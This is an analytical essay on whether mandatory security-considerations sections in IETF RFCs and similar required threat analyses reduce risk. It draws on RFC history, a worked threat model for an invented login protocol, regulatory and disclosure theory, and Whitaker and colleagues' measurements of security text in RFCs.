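# Required Threat Analysis in Technical Standards and AI Specifications: Does It Reduce Risk?

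## What a required threat analysis is and where the rule came from

A required analysis is a written account of risks that an author must supply before someone else will approve a document, product or rule. In one long-running public example, every RFC (Request for Comments, the document series in which internet standards appear) has had to include a section on security since October 1993. Governments require a similar analysis before they regulate, and AI developers, conferences and protocol designers have adopted their own versions. It is an open question whether such requirements change designs and reduce harm or only produce standard wording.

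Sections under the same heading can differ greatly in substance. In *Assigned Numbers*, an 86-page register of the code numbers that internet protocols share, Reynolds and Postel (March 1990) wrote one sentence on security: "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." The security section in a later specification of SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, covers who can attack, how they would do it and what would stop them. Rescorla and Korver (2003) reprint it as a worked example in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. According to the section, even fairly casual users can connect to a mail server directly and make a message look as if someone else sent it. SMTP has no means of proving who the sender is, so real protection has to come from digital signatures on the message itself.

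### Standards and the body that writes them

A technical standard is a published description of how something must behave so that products from different makers work together. For example, any mail program can reach any mail server because both follow SMTP. But a weakness in a standard also appears in every product that follows it faithfully. These weaknesses can also last, because network protocols can run for decades and are harder to patch than ordinary software (Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues, 2019, *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*).

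The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of volunteers, writes most internet standards. The publication process described in *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993) still broadly applies. A working group revises a draft until its members think it is ready, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (the committee of the IETF's area directors) reviews it, and the RFC Editor publishes it as an RFC (Request for Comments). An RFC never changes after publication, so authors fix a bad one by writing another. The security rule covers all RFCs, including those that set no standard, such as informational documents, descriptions of experiments, and a few jokes.

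### A threat model for an invented login protocol

The core of a good security section is a threat model, which states what needs protection, who might attack it, what they can do, and which attacks are out of scope. In their default threat model for the internet, Rescorla and Korver assume that the computers at both ends have not been compromised and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between them. This attacker can read, remove, or alter any packet, or forge one that seems to come from a trusted machine. Weaker attackers also matter. A passive attacker only reads packets, for instance by joining the victim's wireless network, while a blind attacker can send forged packets but can't see the replies.

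Suppose a designer invents a login protocol called Knock. In the first version, the user's program sends a name and password to a server, the server returns a session number, and the program attaches that number to every later request. The designer first lists what needs protection: the password, the session number, the user's data, and the server's ability to keep answering.

Even the weakest attacker can defeat this version by reading the password as it crosses the network. In the second version, the program instead sends a hash of the password, a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the original. But the attacker can record the hash and send it again later, getting in without learning the password. In the third version, the server first sends a fresh random number, called the challenge, and the program replies with a hash of the password and the challenge together, so an old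 reply no longer works.

The designer then goes through the attacks that Rescorla and Korver tell every author to consider. Several of the designer's answers rely on TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that protects web pages.

| Attack | What the attacker does to the third version | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Records one challenge and its reply, then tries common passwords offline until one fits | Runs Knock inside TLS, which hides both |
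| Replay | Sends an old reply again | Nothing more; the server never reuses a challenge |
| Message insertion | Guesses a valid session number and sends a request with it | Draws session numbers at random from a huge range |
| Message deletion | Blocks the logout message, so that the session stays open | Makes the server end idle sessions |
| Modification | Rewrites a request that follows a genuine login | Relies on TLS, which detects altered data |
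| Man-in-the-middle | Poses as the server, passes on the real server's challenge, and uses the victim's reply | Makes the program check the server's certificate first |
| Denial of service | Starts thousands of logins and abandons them, filling the server's memory | Limits unfinished logins per address, and admits that an attack from many machines would still work |

The two remaining cases are an infected laptop and a break-in at the server. An attacker who has infected the user's laptop can read the password as the user types it. The designer puts this out of scope, explaining that no login protocol can protect a machine the attacker already controls. A break-in at the server is harder to dismiss. Rescorla and Korver ask for particular care where compromising a single system would compromise the whole protocol, as it would with Knock's server. To check replies, the server must store every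 password, or something that works just as well in its place, so an attacker who stole that one file could log in to every account.

Because TLS hides the traffic, the challenge is no longer worth its drawbacks. The designer drops it, sends the password through the encrypted channel, and has the server keep only a deliberately slow hash of each password, so a thief who steals the file of hashes still has to guess the passwords. Supporters of required analysis hope that writing the section will lead designers to change their protocols in this way.

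Rescorla and Korver require an author who relies on a lower layer to specify which protections that layer has to provide and what the combined system then guarantees. The sentence "Implementers should run Knock over TLS" would not meet this requirement alone, because it specifies neither. It is boilerplate, risk text that would fit many other documents equally well.

### From one sentence to 44 pages

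Security sections are older than the rule. At least two RFCs had one before *Assigned Numbers*, which Whitaker and colleagues call the first. In October 1989 the IETF's *RFC 1122* (1989), on the software that connects a computer to the internet, ended with a security section warning that the network gives little protection against forged source addresses. That December, Reynolds (1989) wrote in the security section of *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a memo on the worm that had spread across the network the year before, that the memo would not have been possible if security had not been "so widely ignored". Neither section was required. The instructions then in force, set out in Postel's *Request for Comments on Request for Comments* (1989), covered page length, fonts and postal addresses but did not mention security.

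The obligation came in October 1993, when Postel rewrote those instructions to include a one-sentence rule that every RFC must have, near its end, a section "that discusses the security considerations of the protocol or procedures" it is mainly about. Postel did not explain what the discussion should contain or who would judge it. The memo itself set a poor example, since its security section states only that it raises no security issues and refers readers to section 6, on introductions, instead of section 8, which contains the new rule. As a sample for authors to copy, Postel appended part of an April Fools' memo on sending internet traffic by pigeon. The pigeon memo's security section does address a threat, recommending encryption when the birds fly in "a tactical environment".

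Taken literally, the rule should have ended the one-sentence disclaimer that security was not discussed, but the disclaimer was still common more than three years later. In March 1997 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the internet's technical direction, brought 24 specialists together at Bell Labs. *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998) records that they wanted the disclaimer gone from future RFCs and thought authors would need guidance on what an acceptable analysis looks like. They proposed that each RFC "meaningfully address security" and sort its threats by whether the protocol, some outside mechanism, or nothing deals with them. If nothing did, the author was to warn readers against using the protocol in places exposed to that attack.

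Atkinson (1997) wrote the first guidance, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, that June, but it expired as a draft. Rescorla and Korver started again in 1999 and published RFC 3552 in July 2003, almost ten years after the original rule. It is 44 pages long, and much of it is a tutorial. According to its abstract, security sections had "been relatively weak".

RFC 3552 spells out what "discuss" requires. Authors must state which attacks are out of scope and why, which ones the protocol fails to stop, and which ones it stops. They must consider at least the first six attacks in the table above and identify possible denial-of-service attacks. They may not simply assume a friendly network, and must consider use across the whole internet with no firewalls, if only to justify leaving that case out. Rescorla and Korver also ask for a description of the residual risk, which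 is the danger left once the defences are in place, and of the dangers of using the protocol for purposes it doesn't suit.

Most of this is a duty to disclose. Rescorla and Korver state that no protocol has to withstand every attack. In their model text for the old Unix password login, they acknowledge that passwords have at most eight characters, that an attacker can capture them from the network, and that delays between guesses are "effective only to the extent that attackers are impatient". An author could publish that text without changing the login. The exception is a note that the steering group will generally not approve standards without strong authentication. This is a requirement on the design, so disclosure alone cannot satisfy it.

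The rule first appeared in 1993, in Postel's instructions, RFC 1543, but some accounts give later dates. Postel and Reynolds (1997), in *Instructions to RFC Authors*, replaced that memo with RFC 2223 and left the wording on security unchanged, as Whitaker and colleagues confirm. RFC 2223 then became the document to cite. Rescorla and Korver (1999) credited RFC 1543 in the first draft of their guidelines, but by 2003 they credited RFC 2223, as does at least one IETF tutorial. Accounts that give 1998 probably take the date from Bellovin's report or from Scott (1998), whose *Guide for Internet Standards Writers* put a discussion of security first among the sections that the steering group may require in a standard.

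The guidelines have become dated, and Nir and Westerlund (2016) drafted a replacement, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. Its abstract repeats the original complaint about weak sections word for word. The planned additions included pervasive passive monitoring (the bulk collection of traffic), but progress had stalled, according to slides for the *Security Considerations* tutorial at a later IETF meeting. The IETF has since made a narrower update, on the short-lived numbers that protocols use to label packets and queries.

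### Who enforces the rule

The IETF's *Checklist for Internet-Drafts (IDs) submitted for RFC publication* (2008) lists the required section with the abstract and the table of contents, and it is easy to check that all three exist. Judging the section requires a review gate, a point at which someone other than the author can stop a document because its analysis is poor.

The IETF's Security Directorate, a group of volunteer experts, reviews drafts, but the power to block them belongs to the steering group. In *Security Area*, a report from March 1991, Crocker already listed security review of RFCs among the area's tasks and mentioned the "limited number of people knowledgeable about security in protocols". In April 1995, Schiller and Galvin described the directorate as advisory, with no power to set standards. Its members now read drafts as they near approval and send comments to the authors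 and the area directors. The steering group must approve every standard, and any of its members can enter a "discuss" position, which normally holds the document until the author has dealt with the objection.

RFC 3552, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, went through the same process, and the IETF's record includes the steering group's comments on the draft. One reviewer thought it focused too much on mechanisms and too little on architecture. Another found a copying error in the sample section that Rescorla and Korver had taken from VRRP, a protocol that lets a spare router take over from a failed one. The same reviewer mentioned that security considerations were among the issues delaying VRRP itself.

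Engineers notice that security review can block a protocol. *Whither Deprecating TCP-MD5?: A light dose of reality vs. IETF process* (Haas, 2018), a slide deck, opens with a new protocol coming before the security area directors, who shout that its security considerations are not adequate. The scene is a frustrated router engineer's caricature, so it is weak evidence of how often such rejections happen or whether they are fair.

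IETF participants have long disagreed about which of these measures most improved security in its specifications. On the IETF Discussion mailing list in 2014, Ted Lemon wrote that the IETF used to "routinely handwave about security" and credited RFC 3552 with the improvement. Dave Crocker replied that RFC 3552 was useful, but that the real change came much earlier, when the steering group changed what it required of specifications. Brian Carpenter agreed with Crocker and pointed to Bellovin's report, which set the aspiration, and to a separate RFC that set technical requirements. These are participants' recollections, not measurements. If Crocker is right, an organisation that copies the rule by adopting the section without the steering group leaves out the more important part.

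The gate also depends on scarce labour. Bellovin reports that the IETF is a volunteer organisation, that protocol designers often lack the time, interest or training for security work, and that nobody can order security experts to do it for them.

### Privacy, and the web's questionnaire

The IETF has no equivalent rule for privacy. In 2013 the IAB published RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, which describes threats such as surveillance, the linking of separate records about one person, and the reuse of data for a purpose the person did not agree to. It also gives designers questions to work through, such as whether the protocol exposes more identifiers than it needs. But RFC 6973 is guidance. Whether a given RFC needs a privacy section depends on its content, and the RFC's authors make that judgement first.

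The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises much of what web browsers do, uses a *Self-Review Questionnaire: Security and Privacy* for new browser features. It asks designers what information the feature exposes to websites, whether that is the minimum it needs, how the feature behaves in private browsing, and whether the specification has both a security section and a privacy section. Groups submit their answers when they ask for review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group and its privacy and security reviewers. The W3C advises designers to start early, while the feature is still easy to change, whereas an RFC's security section comes near the end of the document and can be written last.

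### Related requirements outside internet standards

A regulatory impact assessment is a government's required analysis of a proposed rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. Officials prepare it before the rule takes effect, and in some countries a separate office can send it back.

A model card is a short document published with an AI model that describes its uses, tests and limits. A system card is a longer report by a developer on a released model's capabilities, risks and safeguards.

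AI agents are programs in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions. An agent protocol is a shared format that agents use to call tools or communicate with other agents. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which has its own security-section rule.

### Four tests of effect

People who claim that a required analysis works can mean four quite different things.

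The weakest claim about a required threat analysis is that it is present. *Assigned Numbers* and the 1993 memo that introduced the rule both pass this test. A program can run the test by searching for a heading, so this kind of evidence is plentiful but proves little.

A stronger claim is that the analysis is specific to its subject. One way to check is to imagine the text in another document and ask whether it would look out of place. The SMTP section would, because it discusses forged mail headers and commands that reveal who has an account. "Implementers should run Knock over TLS" would fit almost anywhere with the name changed. Researchers can estimate specificity from the text alone, though length and security vocabulary are imperfect measures of it.

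Even a specific threat analysis may leave the design unchanged. SMTP's section is specific, but its author explained the protocol's weakness to forgery and declined to address it further, so the protocol stayed open to forgery. A defence in a finished standard does not prove that the analysis changed the design either. Rescorla and Korver praise Photuris, a protocol for agreeing on encryption keys, because its server stores nothing until the other side proves it can receive a reply. Readers of the finished text cannot tell whether a required section prompted that idea or the designers had it from the start. Finding out would require drafts from before and after the analysis, records of review, or an experiment in which only some designers have to write a threat analysis.

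The last claim is that the analysis reduced harm, meaning that the product suffered fewer successful attacks or smaller losses than it would have without the analysis. This is the hardest of the four claims to establish because nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise.

A requirement can pass the tests out of order. Rescorla and Korver give the security section two purposes: to make authors think about security while they design, and to inform readers. Informing readers can reduce harm without changing the design, for example if a mail administrator reads the SMTP section and starts requiring signed messages. This works only if somebody reads the section and can act on it.

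## Why a required section might work or become boilerplate

A required threat analysis can reduce risk by influencing authors, implementers and reviewers. An author who has to list possible attacks may think of a new one and change the protocol, as Knock's designer did after considering a stolen password file. Implementers, the programmers who turn a specification into working software, can learn from the section which dangers the protocol leaves to them. The section also gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. If an author writes that nobody can guess a session number, a reviewer can ask how long the numbers are. Because the text stays on record, anyone can point to it if the protocol later fails in a way the author called impossible, and an author who expects that may take more care.

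A required section can also become boilerplate. Many authors write it last, when companies may already be selling products built on the design, which gives the authors a reason to defend it. Authors also judge their own work, so the person who missed an attack is the one who has to find it. An author can write in seconds that a document raises no security issues, but a reviewer may need hours to show that it does. Wording that got one document approved will probably get the next one approved too, so authors copy it. An author can also deal with a threat by telling users to run the protocol only on trusted networks, which passes the risk to people who may never read the warning.

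### The author's choice

A simple model shows when an author would bother. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the author either does a real analysis or pastes in boilerplate, that boilerplate takes no time, and that reviewers never object to a real analysis. The author does the real analysis when

p × D + b > c

An author has reason to do the analysis only if it takes less time than it is likely to save them, both in later repairs and in avoiding a blocked document. Suppose the analysis takes 20 hours and saves the author 2 hours of repairs, while a blocked document adds 100 hours of delay and rewriting. The analysis then takes a net 18 hours, so the author does it only if reviewers catch and block more than 18% of poor sections.

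If p is zero, the size of D doesn't matter, and only authors who would have done the analysis without a rule will do it. An inexperienced author who needs 60 hours will do it only if p is above 0.58. Good guidance that cuts the work to 10 hours lowers the threshold to 0.08. But guidance with model text makes it easier to write boilerplate that looks like analysis, which lowers p.

p also depends on the fault. It is close to 1 when an author leaves the section out, because any reviewer will notice a missing heading. It is much lower when an author writes three plausible sentences under the heading, because the reviewer has to understand the protocol to see what is missing. A rule can therefore get the section into every document without improving its contents.

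Authors who are free to skip the analysis often have a low b. Morgner and Benenson (2018), in *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts*, studied ZigBee, a radio standard for smart-home devices maintained by an alliance of manufacturers. Buyers can't judge how secure a light bulb is, so they don't pay extra for security, and manufacturers gain more from reaching the market early and making it easy for others to build compatible products. To simplify setup, the designers of ZigBee's home-lighting standard left out the key-management device used in the version for commercial buildings. They relied instead on secret keys shared by all the manufacturers under non-disclosure agreements, and one of those keys leaked on Twitter in March 2015. Neither the lighting specification nor those for ZigBee 3.0, Bluetooth 5.0 and LoRaWAN, a long-range radio standard, contained an attacker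 model or security goals. Morgner and Benenson estimate that defining a security model would have added little time to the lighting standard's development, which took more than two years. If they are right, c was small, and the manufacturers skipped the analysis because their b was even smaller.

### From a good section to less harm

Even a real analysis removes only part of the harm. That part is the share of threats the author finds, times the share of those the author acts on, times the share of fixes that work. If each share is one half, the analysis removes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the harm. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all threats as equally harmful. Timing matters most for the second share. If the author starts after the design is settled and acts on only a tenth of the threats found, the total falls to 2.5%.

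The rule's effect also excludes threats the author would have found anyway. If authors would have found half of them without the rule, the 12.5% falls to 6.25%. If, in addition, only 40% of authors do a real analysis, the average across all documents is 2.5%.

Preventing even a small share of the harm from a protocol's weaknesses can justify requiring a threat analysis. Suppose users would lose 10,000 hours to those weaknesses, and an analysis that takes the author 20 hours would prevent 6.25% of that loss. The analysis would save 625 hours, but the author would gain only 2 of them and would sensibly skip the work. This gap between the author's gain and everyone else's is the basic economic argument for the requirement.

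### Required planning as a kind of regulation

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, developed that argument for factories and food plants. Under management-based regulation, a government requires firms to study their own risks and plan how to control them, rather than telling them which equipment to use or limiting a result such as the amount of pollution. They find the case for it strongest where firms differ too much for one prescription to fit them all and where the result is hard to measure. Protocols meet both conditions, because a login protocol and a routing protocol need different defences, and nobody can measure before release how often attackers will succeed.

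A firm usually knows its own risks better than any inspector, but it may not have studied them because it expected the study to cost more than the findings would be worth. Once a rule requires the study, the firm may find changes that pay for themselves.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first faces the same kind of choice as the author above. It plans when the expected penalty for not planning, plus the expected payoff from carrying out the plan, exceeds the cost of planning. The firm learns what the plan is worth to it only after planning, and it may then prefer not to carry the plan out. If the plan turns out to be profitable, a requirement to plan is enough. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this idea, since it requires firms to write plans for using less but not to follow them. If the plan would cost the firm money, the government also has to make the firm carry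 it out. Coglianese and Lazer think firms most commonly want neither to plan nor to act.

A duty to disclose threats resembles the Massachusetts law. On its own, it would probably lead to easy fixes, such as longer session numbers, while weaknesses that are harder to fix would be acknowledged but left in place.

Enforcing the follow-through can discourage firms from planning at all, as an example from Coglianese and Lazer shows. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so its expected gain is $100,000, and it plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $2 million measure that helps only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to take, the expected loss of $200,000 outweighs the expected gain, and the firm is better off not planning. A firm that does plan has a reason to hide what it finds,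 especially hazards that inspectors would not spot themselves.

The same incentive invalidates one assumption of the author's-choice model, that reviewers never object to a real analysis. If reviewers hold up one honest section in ten because of a weakness the author admitted, honest authors also risk losing 10 hours on average, and p has to exceed 0.28 instead of 0.18. If reviewers hold up honest sections more often than they catch evasive ones, authors will write evasive ones.

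Coglianese and Lazer suggest that regulators get involved early where the criteria for a good plan are unclear or where firms might treat planning as "a paper exercise". An early reviewer can also act as a consultant, which lowers c as well as raising p. Deciding how detailed to make the rule is harder. Inspectors can't enforce a vague rule consistently, but a very detailed one keeps firms from fitting the analysis to the case. Some regulators pair a general binding rule with more specific guidance, and the IETF does something similar with its one-sentence rule and 44 pages of guidelines.

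Their theory has a problem that is hard to fix. Governments require planning because they can't measure results or prescribe solutions, but the same lack of knowledge makes it difficult for them to recognise a good plan. Similarly, when a reviewer knows less about a protocol, the author's own analysis would be more useful, but it is also easier for the author to fake.

### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is more pessimistic about what happens once somebody starts checking. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, he asked why auditing in Britain and North America had grown so rapidly since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He argued that organisations build records and control systems so that an auditor will have something to inspect, and that producing those records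 can displace the work they were meant to describe. The checking is a ritual in the sense that it reassures the people watching, whether or not it improves anything.

In security sections, authors will therefore supply whatever reviewers can check. If reviewers look for a list of named attacks, authors will write one, with a sentence under each. Raising p would then make the section match the checklist more closely, but the protocol might stay the same.

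In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) acknowledged that the earlier thesis had no explicit model of how these effects build up inside organisations. Power supplied one based on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone trace a reported figure back to its origin. People who repeatedly produce such records come to treat them as the facts of performance, even when they know the records distort it, and they extend the practice to new areas without being told to. But Power also concluded that auditing is not inherently harmful. An audit trail can make visible a value that can be easy to ignore when nobody records it, and give people a way to act on it. Similarly, a required security heading at least makes security something that somebody has to deal with.

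### The case against disclosure, and its defenders

Mandated disclosure rules require a better-informed party to give information to a less-informed one, as with loan terms, surgical consent forms and contract small print. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that such rules regularly fail because success depends on a long series of unlikely steps by the lawmaker, the discloser and the reader. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) states more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

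Several of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's points about the people who write disclosures apply directly to security sections. A vague mandate gives writers little guidance. For example, a doctor who must describe the side effects that matter to a patient has to guess which of aspirin's to mention, from heartburn to a life-threatening allergic reaction. Writers can also obey the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that one unit of the University of Michigan hospital used the same boilerplate consent statement for all its different procedures.

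Disclosure requirements can also make honest organizations look worse. The Clery Act, a US law, requires roughly 6,600 colleges to publish their crime figures. A college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report crimes will have more crimes to publish, so it looks more dangerous than a careless one.

An empty disclosure may even protect the person who makes it. Courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term partly because the seller hid it, but a seller who provided the required form can argue that nothing was hidden. Similarly, a designer who wrote "use only on trusted networks" in a threat analysis can blame anyone who used the design on other networks.

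Ben-Shahar and Schneider's points about readers apply less well to specifications. They mostly describe people who face an unfamiliar choice once and receive many other disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it, and many implementers read specifications regularly as part of their work. Implementers may still skip the section, but they are better able to use it than a patient is to use a consent form.

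The best-known defenders of disclosure, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, had already accepted that many schemes fail. *Full Disclosure* (2007) argues that a scheme can work if people get the information when they are deciding, in a form that fits how they already decide, and if disclosers notice the changed choices and respond. Restaurant hygiene grades are a standard example. A diner sees the letter in the window before going in, and the owner sees the diner walk away. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that the grades in Los Angeles County seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to improve their hygiene. But they doubt that many subjects can be reduced to one letter, and they expect lawmakers to keep adding items until a simple disclosure is no longer simple. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their 2014 book, leaves the matter more open. Its subtitle says that the best architecture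 of disclosure "remains TBD".

Coglianese and Lazer treat a disclosure rule as a simple form of required planning if its purpose is to make managers more aware of the harm their firm does. Their work suggests that such a rule can succeed even if no outsider reads the result, because the writer has had to collect the information. On this view, evidence that readers ignore disclosures doesn't settle whether a required threat analysis works.

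### What each view predicts

If Coglianese and Lazer are right, analyses should be better where review is stronger. Sections should improve when a competent reviewer gains the power to block documents, even if the rule's wording stays the same. They should stay poor where reviewers lack time or expertise. Most design changes should be inexpensive fixes. Measured harm should fall somewhat, though Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge such gains too small or unreliable for these strategies to be society's main approach to environmental protection.

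Power's original thesis implies that nearly every document will contain the section, the sections will grow longer and more alike as authors learn what reviewers look for, and designs will change little. His later work allows for an exception when a required heading raises a risk that designers had previously left out altogether.

If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, accidents should keep happening through disclosed weaknesses, because authors disclosed them instead of fixing them and the people at risk didn't act on the information. Longer sections should work no better than short ones. Fung, Graham and Weil's argument suggests that the analysis will help when someone turns it into a short grade that people can compare when choosing a product, and that long prose alone will help little.

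Longer security sections after 1993 would fit nearly all of these accounts, so length doesn't help distinguish them. Cases where reviewers became stricter but the rule didn't change would be far more informative.

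## What changed in internet standards after the rule

RFCs contain far more text about security than they did before 1993. The fullest measurement comes from Whitaker and colleagues, who analysed 8,437 RFCs, from the first in April 1969 to August 2018. They compared three periods: before Postel's rule of October 1993, between the rule and Rescorla and Korver's guidelines of July 2003, and after the guidelines. They concluded that even a one-sentence rule had "profound positive effects" on how authors discussed security. Their counts are good evidence that the amount of text about security grew, but weaker evidence that the rule caused the growth.

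### Six measures

Whitaker and colleagues can compute three of their measures with a simple search program. It checks whether an RFC has a section headed "Security Considerations", counts the section's words, and counts how many of ten topics the section mentions. They took the topics from the headings of the 2003 guidelines and gave each a list of keywords. A section counts as mentioning a topic if it contains any of that topic's keywords.

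The other three measures required sorting the paragraphs of every RFC into security text and everything else. Security text here means text that an expert would recognise as a warning about a possible security problem. The measures are the number of words of security text in the whole RFC, the share of that text inside the security section, and the section's density, which is the share of the section that is security text.

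| Average | Before the rule | Between rule and guidelines | After the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Words in the section | 39 | 170 | 324 |
| Share of the ten topics mentioned | 0.009 | 0.068 | 0.130 |
| Words of security text in the whole RFC | 319 | 952 | 1,277 |
| Share of that text inside the section | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Density of the section | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

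The figures for the section itself exclude RFCs that don't have one. Whitaker and colleagues measured the size of these changes with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. After the rule, d was 1.89 for the change in presence and between 0.47 and 0.69 for the increases in section length, topics and total security text. For the increases after the guidelines, it was between 0.18 and 0.44. The first changes in density and in the share of text inside the section were not statistically significant.

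### Longer sections, few topics

The average section since 2003 mentions 1.3 of the ten topics, a topic coverage of 0.130. Before the rule the average was 0.09 topics, so at least 91% of sections mentioned none. Between the rule and the guidelines the average was 0.68, so at least 32% mentioned none.

Some RFCs raise few security issues, so low coverage is not always a fault. The keywords are also a crude test, because a section that mentions authentication in passing scores the same as one that discusses it for a page. The topics come from guidelines written in 2003, so a section may get no credit for discussing newer dangers. Whitaker and colleagues list attacks that the guidelines lack, including Spectre and Meltdown, which steal secrets by exploiting how processors work, and the hijacking of DNS, the system that turns names into internet addresses.

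The averages also make most sections look longer than they are. About half of all sections have 115 words or fewer, but a few very long ones raise the average. The effect sizes imply a spread in length of about 420 words, which is larger than the average.

Whitaker and colleagues checked their measures against the two sections that Rescorla and Korver offered as models. The rewritten SMTP section has 2,638 words and mentions six topics, more than 98% of RFCs on both counts. But only 61% of it counts as security text, so it falls in the bottom sixth for density. The VRRP section has 416 words and mentions two topics, and nearly all of it counts as security text. RFC 8342, whose section wrongly claimed that the design had no security impact, scored near the middle on most measures. The scores therefore can't separate a good analysis from a bad one, and Whitaker and colleagues warn against using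 them as a standard that RFCs should meet.

### How well the program recognises security text

The last three rows of the table depend on a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Labelling enough paragraphs by hand would have taken too long, so Whitaker and colleagues labelled the 127,551 training paragraphs automatically, marking every paragraph inside a security section as security text and every other paragraph as non-security text. They knew many of these labels were wrong, because authors also discuss security elsewhere in an RFC, but expected the large number of examples to make up for it.

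The program gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the paragraph and rare in others. It compresses the weights of 889 words into 100 numbers, then uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how likely the paragraph is to be security text.

To test the program, two researchers labelled 1,100 randomly chosen paragraphs by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed fairly well (kappa 0.742, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the definition of security text seems usable. Removing garbled paragraphs left 221 that were security text and 793 that were not.

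The program found about 124 of the 221 security paragraphs (a recall of 56%) and missed about 97. It also wrongly marked about 86 other paragraphs as security text, so 59% of the paragraphs it marked were correct (its precision). Its overall accuracy was 82%. A program that labeled every paragraph "not security" would have scored 78% without finding any security text.

These errors probably weren't equally common in every period. Few early RFCs had a security section, so nearly all their paragraphs entered the training set as non-security text, even those about passwords or forged addresses. The program therefore learned the vocabulary of later security sections and may miss earlier warnings that used different words. That would make the rise from 319 words look steeper than it was.

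Whitaker and colleagues also didn't divide the total count by the length of the RFC. If RFCs grew longer over the years, the count would rise even if authors gave security the same share of their attention.

The density figures are partly circular, because the program learned what security text looks like from the security sections. It caught only 56% of the security text in the hand-labelled sample, yet it marked more than 80% of the text in security sections as security text. Density also can't detect boilerplate, since "Implementers should run Knock over TLS" would probably count as security text. The small fall in density fits with some padding, since longer sections tended to have lower density, but longer sections may also need to explain more of how the protocol works.

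### Whether the rule caused the growth

The rule can't explain much of the section's presence in RFCs. Whitaker and colleagues report that the share of RFCs with the section rose from 0% to over 90% in a single year before the rule, and their figures suggest that this happened well before 1993. The first section they count is in *Assigned Numbers* (RFC 1060, March 1990), and the rule came in RFC 1543. RFCs are numbered in order of publication, so fewer than 500 appeared between the two. But more than 400 RFCs, 27% of all those published before the rule, had the section, so about six in seven RFCs from that interval must have had it.

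Whitaker and colleagues suggest that either the rule formalised an existing consensus or authors knew it was coming and acted early. A gap of about three years favours the first explanation. These early sections averaged 39 words, which left little room for analysis.

The evidence is better for the section's length and coverage, which Whitaker and colleagues report rose only after the rule. But their tests compare averages for whole periods, and these would differ even if both had risen steadily without a rule. For example, if the average section had grown by 13 words a year from 20 words in 1990, the averages for the same three periods would be about 40, 131 and 293 words. The actual averages were 39, 170 and 324. The middle one is higher than steady growth would give, so something may have sped up the growth in the 1990s, but the comparison can't identify it.

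In the same years, the internet grew from a research network into a commercial one, and strangers began to attack it for money. The Bell Labs workshop asked for better security sections in 1997. Dave Crocker recalled that the steering group's demands on authors made the real difference. Whitaker and colleagues describe the rule as "effectively enforced", but they didn't measure enforcement. If reviewers became stricter between 1993 and 2003, the averages for that decade combine their effect with that of the rule. Separating the two would require finding out when reviewers became stricter and comparing the yearly figures before and after.

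Most of the added security text lies outside the section that the rule covers. Security text inside the section levelled off at around 250 words soon after the rule, while the total for the whole RFC reached 1,277 words. Whitaker and colleagues found no sign that authors had moved text into the section from elsewhere. The rule may have made authors think about security throughout the document, or authors may have been growing more concerned about security anyway and would have written most of this text without a rule.

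A comparison group could help decide between these readings. Whitaker and colleagues knew of no other standards body with a similar requirement. They mention 5G, whose standards left outside researchers to work out the security goals, but a single example chosen because it went badly can't serve as a comparison group. They also seem to have overlooked the W3C. Sporny (2026), writing on the W3C's public security mailing list, said that its specifications have had to record the results of a threat analysis "for many years now". Comparing bodies that adopted such rules at different dates would be a much stronger test, because a worldwide rise in concern about attacks should affect all of them at once, while a rule should affect only the body that adopts it.

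### Text that arrives late

The IETF also keeps the drafts that come before an RFC, so Whitaker and colleagues could study when authors write about security. They collected 125,946 versions of 33,706 proposed documents, of which 6,831 became RFCs. They measured how far through the drafting process each version was, so the first of two versions counts as half complete.

All six measures rise as drafts near completion. The correlations are high, between 0.79 and 0.94, but they seem to rest on only ten averages, one for each tenth of the process. They show that the averages climb fairly steadily, though the rise could still be small.

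Whitaker and colleagues report that about half of drafts start with little security text and gain almost none, while the other half gain more as they develop. They infer this because the median length of security text barely changes while lengths in the upper half rise steeply. This is a reasonable reading, but they did not follow individual drafts, so some may have moved from one half to the other.

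In the last versions, the sections become more similar in density. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that some authors are conforming to what they think the IETF expects, by adding security text to thin sections or filler to dense ones. Power's account of auditing predicts this kind of convergence.

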